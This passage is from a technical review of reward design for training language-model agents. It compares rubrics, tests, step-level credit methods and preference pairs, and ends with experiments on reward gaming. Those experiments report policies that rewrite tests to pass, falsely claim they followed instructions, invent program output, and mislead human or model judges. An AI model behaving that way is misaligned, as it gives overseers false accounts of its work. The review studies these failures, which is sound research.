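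However, higher accuracy does not always produce a better policy. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, compared several rubric-based reward models by training policies with them. The most accurate of the models that judge answers in pairs produced a GRPO policy that scored below its starting model on IFEval. The policy had learned to claim in its answers that it had followed the instructions. When Liu and Wang trained their own rubric writer to improve preference accuracy, its rubrics agreed less with experts' rubrics. Plesner and colleagues also found that the grader closest to their reference graders was not reliably the best for training.

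Liu and Wang write their rubrics from the instruction alone. A rubric written by contrasting two answers can omit a requirement that both answers meet or both miss. For example, if neither of two patches changes the existing tests, such a rubric may not mention the tests.

### Mixing program checks with rubric scores

Weng and colleagues' full reward adds program checks for requirements such as length, format and forbidden words. It averages the rubric score, the share of checks passed and the overall rating, whose weight shrinks during training. Adding the checks raised the average score on the three tests from 47.8 to 49.9, mainly because the policy followed precise instructions better. The researchers did not train with the checks alone, which covered too little of what makes a good answer.

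Yu and colleagues instead compared a mixture with answer checks alone. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model separately on three collections of questions about images, using either a check on the final answer or a rubric that mixed program checks and model judgements. Each task had about three criteria, and a program could settle about 61% of them. The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training. After training on the three collections, it averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the answer check, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the mixed rubric. For both methods, the researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best of ten saved versions, so the scores after training are somewhat optimistic. They did not train with model judgements alone. Mixtures beat rubrics in one study and answer checks in the other, but neither study tested a mixture against both of its parts.

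The rule for combining the scores matters too. Consider the four runs on the date bug again, with the rubric that has only positive weights. "Gated" follows Yu and colleagues, whose method gives no reward if an essential criterion fails. (It also rescales scores within a group, which the table leaves out.) "Hard rules first" follows Liu and Wang, who count the mandatory rules that an answer meets and use its other qualities only to break ties. Suppose that fixing the bug and leaving the existing tests unchanged are both mandatory, and that the grader judges every criterion correctly:

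| Run | Tests | Rubric | Average of the two | Gated | Hard rules first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed the bug and added a test | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| 2. Fixed the bug, no new test | 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 2.50 |
| 3. Tried to fix the bug and failed | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 4. Rewrote the tests and left the bug | 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.50 |

Averaging rewards an agent more for rewriting the tests than for failing honestly. Gating gives both the same reward, and putting hard rules first ranks the honest failure higher. VARL multiplies a test result by a resemblance score, which also acts as a gate. Gating works less well on hard tasks, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails an essential criterion.

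### Rubrics and tests for choosing between patches

For software agents, Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubrics with tests by using each to choose among finished patches. Two Qwen3 models each made 16 attempts at each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. For every bug, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository for up to 30 turns and wrote a rubric. In separate sessions, it wrote new tests, or a patch of its own for comparison. The researchers then used each method to pick the most promising of the 16 patches, and checked whether the pick was correct with the benchmark's hidden tests.

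| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by the agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to the agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by the agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics achieved 56% to 63% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the agent's tests achieved 36% to 38%. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost about $0.29 per bug, compared with $0.52 for tests. When the same model wrote rubrics from the bug report alone, without inspecting the repository, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. Adding the test and rubric scores worked better than using either one alone.

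A model wrote these tests, and such tests often reject correct fixes, so the result is weak evidence about tests written by a project's developers. The experiment used the benchmark's own tests to decide which fixes were correct, so no other method could have beaten them.

Choosing a patch is also easier than supplying a reward for training. The 16 patches already existed, so no model could adapt them to the rubric. In training, the policy would keep producing new patches and could learn which ones the grader wrongly accepts. GRPO would also use the scores of all 16 attempts, while selection needs only the top-ranked patch to be correct. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training with these rubrics to future work.

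### Six kinds of simulated feedback

The broadest comparison of feedback types comes from simulated robots and cars. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, not language models, in ten environments. Six involved walking, running or swimming, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. Each environment had a known reward, which a program used to imitate a person giving six kinds of feedback:

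- ratings of a short stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches
- demonstrations by a trained expert policy
- corrections, in which the expert improves on a given stretch
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The researchers trained a separate reward model on around 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, then used each model's rewards to train a new agent. Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons, the standard choice in preference training.

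Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. This reduced agreement with the true reward least for reward models trained on descriptions, and more for those trained on ratings and comparisons. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences. Agreement with the true reward again did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. In one walking task, the learned reward closely matched the true one but the agent did poorly, while in another, an agent performed nearly as well as the expert despite weak agreement. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single model in one environment but did no better than the typical one in another.

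The simulation probably favours descriptions. The program grouped similar situations and gave each group its average true reward, which is far more precise than a comparison. No person could put accurate values on 10,000 groups of joint angles and speeds. The experiment also used roughly the same number of items for each kind of feedback, although a person might need seconds for a comparison and much longer for a correction. The simulated errors were random and followed a bell curve, whereas people may share biases, such as favouring movement that looks smooth. Metz and colleagues call for studies that measure the errors people make.

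Like a description, a rubric identifies which features of a run are good or bad, instead of judging one run as a whole. The result is therefore encouraging for rubrics, but simulated robots are very different from language-model agents.

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares human preferences with rubrics on long agent tasks. The studies that trained language models used single answers, and Raghavendra and colleagues studied agents but didn't use their rubrics to train any. Results from single answers may not carry over to long tasks, because a reviewer can read two short answers in full but may miss a harmful action in the middle of a 60-turn run. A rubric can direct attention to that action only if the rubric's author thought of it.

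A direct experiment would train several copies of one agent on the same tasks and spend the same amount on each kind of feedback. Reviewers would compare pairs of runs for one copy, experts would write rubrics for another, and engineers would write automated tests for a third. A fourth copy would train on both tests and rubrics to show whether the combination works better than either alone. Other experts would need to judge the results without using any of the training rewards, since an evaluation scored by rubrics would favour the copy trained on them.

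## Experiments on judging single actions, segments or whole trajectories

A single verdict on a long run doesn't show which actions caused the result. Working that out is called credit assignment. Researchers have tried to improve it by judging single actions or segments, using either new labels or only the final results.

### One verdict for six turns

The agent in the date example ends with a patch that passes the tests, so GRPO gives every token in the run the same positive advantage. Training reinforces the edit at turn 3, which broke another date format, as strongly as the useful search at turn 2. If the agent had run out of turns before it repaired the mistake, training would have penalised the search and the edit equally.

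Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split a run's advantage (before scaling) into three parts:

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

Here R is the run's final reward and μ is the average reward. V is the expected reward just before a given turn, and Q is the expected reward just after the agent chooses its action. Only Q − V is due to the turn itself. R − Q is luck later in the run, and V − μ is the head start from earlier turns.

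Suppose the agent fixes the date bug in half of its attempts. By turn 3 it has found the relevant code, so its chance of success has risen to 60%. The faulty edit lowers the chance to 50%, but the run goes on to pass:

1 − 0.5 = (1 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.5)

The edit gets an advantage of +0.5, although its own contribution was −0.1. Such errors would cancel out over enough attempts, because good edits lead to a pass more often than bad ones. But a group may contain only eight attempts, and each extra turn adds randomness to the outcome.

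Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, measured how often the value of a step differs from the outcome of its run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Early in training, 22.0% of the steps in failed runs brought the agent closer to its goal, while about 65.3% of the steps in successful runs did not.

Credit is also harder to assign for agents than for long written solutions. Zhang points out that tools can return different results each time, and the record of a run may omit something that affected the outcome, such as a server's hidden state. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may then not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Restoring the earlier state and trying both the action and an alternative would show this, but feeding the same text back to the model does not restore the environment.

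### From video clips to steps in mathematics

Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of an agent's behavior. Comparing clips took only slightly longer than comparing single moments, and the comparisons were significantly more helpful. Earlier researchers had people compare whole runs. By switching to clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Their reward model scored each moment and used the total for each clip to predict which one people would choose. The policy therefore got a reward at every step, even though people had judged only clips.

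Language models were first tested this way on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. One version learned from final answers alone, while another imitated solutions written by people. A reward model then picked the best of 96 attempts at each problem. The version trained on final answers got 16.6% of the answers wrong, and the one trained on human solutions got 14.8% wrong. The reasoning differed much more. Among problems answered correctly, 12.4% of the answer-trained version's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% for the version trained on human solutions.

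Uesato and colleagues also had people mark the first major mistake in sampled solutions, and trained a reward model on the resulting step labels. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced a policy with a final-answer error rate of 12.9% and a reasoning error rate of 3.8%. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct gave similar rates of 12.7% and 3.4%. This second reward model's scores for single steps agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, perhaps because correct steps are easier to recognise than a correct final answer. Both policies had first been trained to imitate human solutions. The reasoning error rates are uncertain. The 3.8% could be as low as 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or as high as 7.1% if one was enough.

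In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues also collected human labels for each step of a solution, and found that step labels had a clearer advantage over outcome labels on harder mathematics.

### Grading one step with an expert's rubric

For an agent, the most direct equivalent is a grader that reads the history up to a turn and scores the action there. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for one step of a search agent, where the agent rewrites a user's question as a search query. The team, from the investment company Vanguard, built the reward in four stages:

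1. Experts rated about 100 rewritten queries by whether the documents they retrieved answered the question, and explained why.
2. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed.
3. They checked a model grader's scores against expert ratings that they had held back.
4. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a weighted average of the rubric score and a score for the retrieved documents.

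The baseline was a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Suppose none of eight queries brings the answer into the top three results, but one brings it to seventh place. A pass/fail check on the top three gives them all 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A rubric can still give a higher score to the query that kept the right names. Rewards differed within 44% of groups under the combined reward, compared with 6.5% under the sparse one. Retrieval improved by up to 6%, measured by whether the answer appears in the top three results.

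This is encouraging for tasks where experts can recognise a good intermediate step, especially as it took only 100 ratings. But the gain came from the combined reward, which also scored retrieval in finer gradations. The experiment is also much simpler than scoring 60 dependent turns, because the search engine and the model that wrote the final answer stayed fixed. According to Zhang, a grader's opinion of a step is only a proxy for its effect until someone compares it with what happens when the run continues.

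### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Step scores can also come from final results, without a grader. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), as Cheng and colleagues describe it, looks for situations that several attempts have in common:

1. The agent makes a group of attempts at one task.
2. The software finds every state that occurs more than once, whether in different attempts or at different times in one attempt.
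3. Each action taken from that state gets the final reward of its run, reduced for every turn still to come.
4. GRPO's formula, applied only to the actions from that state, gives each one a step advantage. The software adds this to the run's ordinary GRPO advantage.

GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state, so no action scores higher because it started from a better position. But luck later in the run still affects the scores. For example, two attempts at the date bug might both have read the file and changed nothing yet. If the first makes the faulty edit, repairs it and passes, while the second makes the right edit, then spoils it and fails, GiGPO gives the faulty edit a higher score than the right one.

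Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, fixes this by joining all the attempts into one graph, with states as points and actions as arrows. It finds the shortest known path from each state to success, then rewards actions according to how close they bring the agent to the goal. Suppose the repaired file in the first attempt is identical to the correct file in the second. The second attempt's edit then led to a state one step from success (submitting the patch), while the first attempt's faulty edit led to a state two steps away. GraphGPO therefore gives the correct edit a higher reward, even though it comes from a failed run.

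The table gives success rates in percent for small Qwen2.5 models. WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle that the model receives as images.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 71.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 |
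| Sokoban, 3 billion | 67.1 | 76.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld came from comparing actions within a state, and the graph added little. On Sokoban, the graph mattered as much as those comparisons. Most scores are averages over three repeated tests, which don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

These environments suit GiGPO because their states repeat exactly, and a state that occurs only once gets no step advantage. States repeat less in web search, where two agents will seldom have read the same pages in the same order. GiGPO has a weaker record on other tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO over four tasks and several turn limits. GiGPO averaged 40.9% and GRPO 39.5% with a 4-billion-parameter model, but with an 8-billion-parameter model GiGPO averaged 42.0%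 and GRPO 45.5%.

A developer can create repeated states on purpose by restarting the agent from the same point. Li and colleagues' method, RTPO, does this for every turn, beginning with the last. Once the later turns have improved, a run with a good early action is less likely to fail because of a later mistake. They report an improvement of 21.5% over methods that score whole runs and 10.8% over other turn-level methods. RTPO needs more computation because, with groups of eight, it generates seven new continuations from each turn, or 42 for the date bug's six turns. The environment also has to return to the exact state each time.

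### Tracking how predictable the answer becomes

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) assigns credit to individual tool calls without needing repeated states or restarts. It is designed for search tasks with a short known answer. At each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer given the run up to that point. A call receives credit if its result raises that probability.

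The calculation starts from a gap d, the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for one tool call is

δ = log(d before the call / d after the call)

Suppose the gap starts at 4.0. The agent runs a search, which only lists some pages, and the gap stays at 4.0. It opens the right page, and the gap falls to 2.0. Repeating the search changes nothing, and opening a misleading page then raises the gap to 2.5. The credits for these four actions are 0, +0.69, 0 and −0.22. They add up to 0.47, which is log(4.0/2.5), so an agent can't raise its total by adding pointless calls.

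The first search gets no credit under this rule, although the agent needed it to find the page. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This gives the first search (0.8 × 0.69)/2.44, or 0.23. Calls near the end also get a share of the final result. The software multiplies each turn's credit by 0.2 and adds it to the run's GRPO advantage.

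Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that required several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The average score covers BrowseComp-Plus, which tests search in a fixed collection of documents, and three tests on the open web.

| Training | 4 billion: BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion: average | 30 billion: BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
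| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, final result only | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Rewarding only the final result produced most of the improvement, and TRACE added about five points to the average score. Models also learned faster with TRACE. At 30 billion parameters, the TRACE model scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus after 160 training steps than the outcome-only model did after 200.

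The smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus depended on the details of the credit rule. It scored 32.4 when credit was the plain change in log-probability. That rule treats a fall in the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 the same as one from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the second halves the gap. Looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO. Most of these variants were trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

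TRACE is harder to apply to the date bug because the known answer would be a reference patch, and a different but equally good fix might make that exact patch less predictable.

### Preference pairs for runs, steps and segments

DPO on whole runs also reinforces any bad turns in the preferred run. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, built preference pairs at three levels to reduce this problem. All three set an expert's run against the agent's own behaviour:

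- For a whole-run pair, the agent attempts the task from the beginning. The pair counts only if its final reward is lower than the expert's.
- For a step pair, the agent takes over from the expert at a given turn and finishes the task. The pair contrasts the two continuations.
- For a segment pair, the agent takes over at the start of a sub-task, such as getting an apple from the fridge, and acts for as many turns as the expert did.

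Both runs in a step pair of this kind have the same opening, but the comparison still covers every later turn. A segment pair also leaves out the turns after the segment. To estimate how good a segment is, the software runs the agent several times from the end of the segment and averages the final rewards. Gao and colleagues tried three ways of dividing runs into segments: using equal lengths, splitting at points where the agent was uncertain, and having GPT-4o identify the sub-tasks.

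They argue that whole-run pairs give a stable signal but don't show clearly what caused success, while step pairs are precise but noisy. A rough calculation shows how large the noise can be. If an agent succeeds about half the time from either of two states, estimating the difference from five continuations per state gives a standard error of 32 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 200 continuations per state. Comparing segments requires estimates for fewer states and can capture actions that only help in combination. The combined method, which trains on all three kinds of pair and introduces short, clear-cut segments first, outperformed earlier methods on three agent benchmarks. That result supports mixing the levels but doesn't show which level works best.

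According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), step pairs also require someone to decide where each step begins and ends, and improving steps separately can make the whole less coherent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, add that a fixed division into steps may not suit a new task, and that training on stored pairs gives an agent no practice at recovering when a search returns useless results.

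Reinforcement learning can make the same kind of comparison on new attempts. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which attempts branch from the same opening steps. When rewards are 0 or 1, its update has the same form as step-level DPO and differs only in how it weights each comparison.

### Why scoring every token equally is wasteful

In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token of the student's run, which seems to avoid the credit problem, but the usual method gives all those scores equal weight. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Is Not Enough*, tested whether help is most useful at the turns where student and teacher disagree most. They restored the student to 286 points in its runs and let it continue for three turns, once alone and once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher. The hint brought no improvement in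 37% of cases. Only a third of the runs had their largest disagreement at the turn where a hint helped most.

LENS-OPD finds the turn with the largest disagreement in each run and tests a hint there. If the hint helps, the student learns to behave the same way without it, and training puts extra weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, success on ALFWorld rose from 36.4% with ordinary distillation to 47.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter student, it rose from 42.8% to 52.4%. When tokens within the chosen turns were weighted equally and the rest of the method stayed the same, scores fell by 5 to 8 points on two of three ALFWorld tests and barely changed on the third, which was the hardest.

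The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. On WebShop, the smaller student succeeded 14.4% of the time, up from 9.6%, but a rival method reached 18.2%. Sun and colleagues also judged hints by the probability the teacher assigned to the student's next actions, not by whether the student completed the task. Ordinary fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations also weights tokens equally, so it may be inefficient in the same way, but they didn't test this.

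### What multi-turn reinforcement learning improves

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent chooses better actions. Zhu and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after GRPO training on two tasks where they could score single actions. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In a multi-turn coding task, they ran unit tests on the code from each turn.

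The researchers sampled 16 actions from each version in the same situations. The trained version did better in only 42.8% of the situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in coding. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in coding. It also went on to complete the task more often than the other version, 51.3% to 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% to 22.9% in coding. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors and keep making sound decisions late in a run.

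The final reward helps explain this, because a run that passes after three repairs earns as much as one that gets everything right the first time. During training on the coding task, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.33 while the average score for single turns fell by 0.10. The turn scores may slightly underrate the trained agent, since code that prints debugging information fails unit tests but can help later.

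An agent that relies on repairs needs time to make them. The next table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts. BFCL is a tool-calling benchmark.

| Task and turn limit | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | GRPO with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a quarter of the turns | 30.3 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake, all turns | 61.6 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
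| Coding, a quarter of the turns | 34.0 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 38.1 |
| Coding, all turns | 48.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
| BFCL, a quarter of the turns | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| BFCL, all turns | 26.4 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 30.8 |

When allowed only a quarter of the turns, agents trained with ordinary GRPO did slightly worse than before training on all three tasks. GiGPO's step-level credit corrected this in FrozenLake, where states repeat, but hardly helped on the other two. Zhu and colleagues got more consistent results by varying the turn limit instead of changing how the reward is assigned to steps. Their method, BudgetMix, picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum for each group of attempts, tells the agent the limit, and gives no reward for unfinished work. This gives the agent a reason to choose well early on, which matters most when an action can't be undone.

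### Cost, mistakes and valid detours

Collecting step labels from people takes a lot of skilled work. Uesato and colleagues needed annotators who could follow the mathematics, and they discarded about 20% of the labelled data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. That left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 short solutions. At one minute per turn, a reviewer would need more than an hour to label a 64-turn software run.

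Their labelling rule saved time but would work badly for agents. Annotators marked only the first major mistake, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect. In the date example, turn 3 would be the first mistake, so the test run that exposed it and the edit that fixed it would both count as wrong. Training on such labels would discourage error recovery, which Zhu and colleagues found to be the main benefit of multi-turn training. A rubric for each turn could do similar harm if its author expected the agent to search before editing and the agent already knew where to look.

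Deriving credit from final results avoids the work of labelling. GraphGPO's extra calculations took 0.13 seconds per training step, compared with 217 seconds for generating the attempts. But derived credit can penalize a valid route. If the graph records only the contents of the repository, running the tests doesn't change the recorded state and looks like a detour from the shortest path, so the agent may learn to submit without testing. Derived credit also repeats the automated verifier's mistakes. If an agent passes by rewriting the tests, a precise method will identify the rewrite as the decisive action and reinforce it.

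The final result remained a useful training signal in these experiments. When Cheng and colleagues removed the whole-run advantage and kept only step credit, success on Sokoban fell from 76.9% to 62.5% for GiGPO and from 87.0% to 83.1% for GraphGPO, although ALFWorld scores barely changed. Tao and colleagues found that giving turn credit too much weight reduced TRACE's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 35.6 to 31.1, about one point above GRPO without turn credit.

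## Experiments on gaming each kind of reward

In most experiments on reward gaming, researchers train a model on a proxy reward and regularly score its outputs with a better measure that training never uses. At first the two scores usually rise together. If the proxy score then keeps rising while the better measure stalls or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the proxy instead of doing the task. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that the fall matters more than the gap between the scores, because a proxy grader that is too generous by a fixed amount would raise the proxy score but couldn't make the better measure fall.

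The better measure can be an exact calculation, a set of hidden tests or a panel of stronger graders. Exact calculations give the firmest evidence, because a model may learn to fool the panel too, but they are available mainly for artificial tasks. Nearly all of these experiments also train models to write single answers, so they show more clearly how gaming develops than how often agents do it.

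### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The measure J predicts training fairly well when a verifier's errors are random. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so a model can't make one more likely by changing its wording. The chance of a systematic error depends on another feature of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the error rate during training.

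Random errors in rewards often do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, and in another study, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3 to 5 points.

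Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic errors on the same task. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90% within 500 steps. The researchers then built one fault at a time into the checker:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on the share of correct answers |
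|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones at random | Slower improvement, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Improvement stalls early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stalls early |
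| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to nearly zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers did limited harm because the models could learn to avoid what caused the rejection. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive text that confused the language detector. Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, it accepted nearly every attempt by about step 50. The attempts in each group then had identical rewards, so the model had little left to learn from.

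The two keywords had different effects because models wrote different things alongside them. Models put "Certainly" in front of otherwise sensible working, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger phrase. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, so that correct answers have a true advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in three correct answers and one wrong one then has an average of +0.5, and if those counts are reversed, the average is −0.5. In further runs with many phrases, common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average led to a stall. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear before they did any damage.

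The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the researchers made the checker accept close answers only if they fell on one side of the correct value. This version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, especially to the larger model, apparently because it pushed every estimate in the same direction.

### Which flaws a model finds

A flaw can affect training only if the model happens to trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which flaw in a model grader a policy will exploit first. They call their measure exposure:

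exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of attempts and fools the grader 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that fools it 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of attempts has an exposure of 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with seven graders. Gaming developed in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the grader accepted most readily in only six of those runs. However, the researchers had planted the patterns by fine-tuning, since the original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. Without planting, no gaming appeared within 300 steps.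 Exposure therefore predicts which of several reachable flaws a policy will exploit first, but the experiment doesn't show how often flaws become reachable in ordinary training.

The policy learned to game the grader only on hard problems, which GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain. In a group of eight attempts, an accepted attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.58 if six are accepted. On a hard problem, a gamed answer is often the only one accepted, so it gets the larger advantage. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would game it. Of two related graders, the policy gamed the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one, because the more accurate grader accepted more of the planted patterns.

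Gaming also starts sooner when the feature that a grader favours tends to occur in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one known bias to an otherwise ordinary rubric score. Six of their eight combinations of bias and task led to gaming, starting between steps 68 and 478. On instruction-following tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model took 116 steps to start exploiting a bonus for certain words, which were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones. It took 478 steps to start exploiting a bonus for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. The self-praise bonus also did the most damage on medical questions, where it lowered the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4.

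A checker's errors may also do more harm when the same mistake is accepted on many tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the answers that the checker accepted were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted mistake, the share fell to 2.5%, because the checker rejected that mistake on the other problems and the model learned to avoid it everywhere. When the checker accepted the same mistake on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, though it varied widely between runs. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, so a developer should probably start with mistakes that the model makes on many tasks.

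### From reward models to persuaded people

Researchers first measured this kind of decline with reward models trained on preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained others on its labels. When they optimised a policy against one of the trained models, the policy's score from the original model rose and then fell, which they called overoptimisation. A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, and continued training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

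Models can still game the reward when people judge their work directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to check them. The model got better at winning approval but not at the tasks. This is worrying for agents, because their runs take much longer to check than a written answer.

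According to Yang and colleagues, later researchers tried to protect reward models by combining several of them, averaging their parameters or separating out the effect of length. Work on model judges has since shown that a stronger judge used to check the results can also fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies gamed judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained against judges that did reason produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. In another study, a policy trained on the scores of a process reward model lost 43% of its apparent gain when researchers rephrased its answers, which means that much of the gain had come from wording.

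### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

A policy can game a rubric by persuading the grader that it met a criterion when it did not, or by meeting the criteria while making the work worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. In the date example, one run rewrote the tests. The grader would be wrong to credit that run with a fix, but the run's useless regression test earned points because of a gap in the rubric.

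Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

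To measure grader error, they looked at what the policy had just learned. At every 25th step, they took the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

The rate is a conservative estimate because a single dissenting panel member is enough to make a credit count as genuine.

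| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

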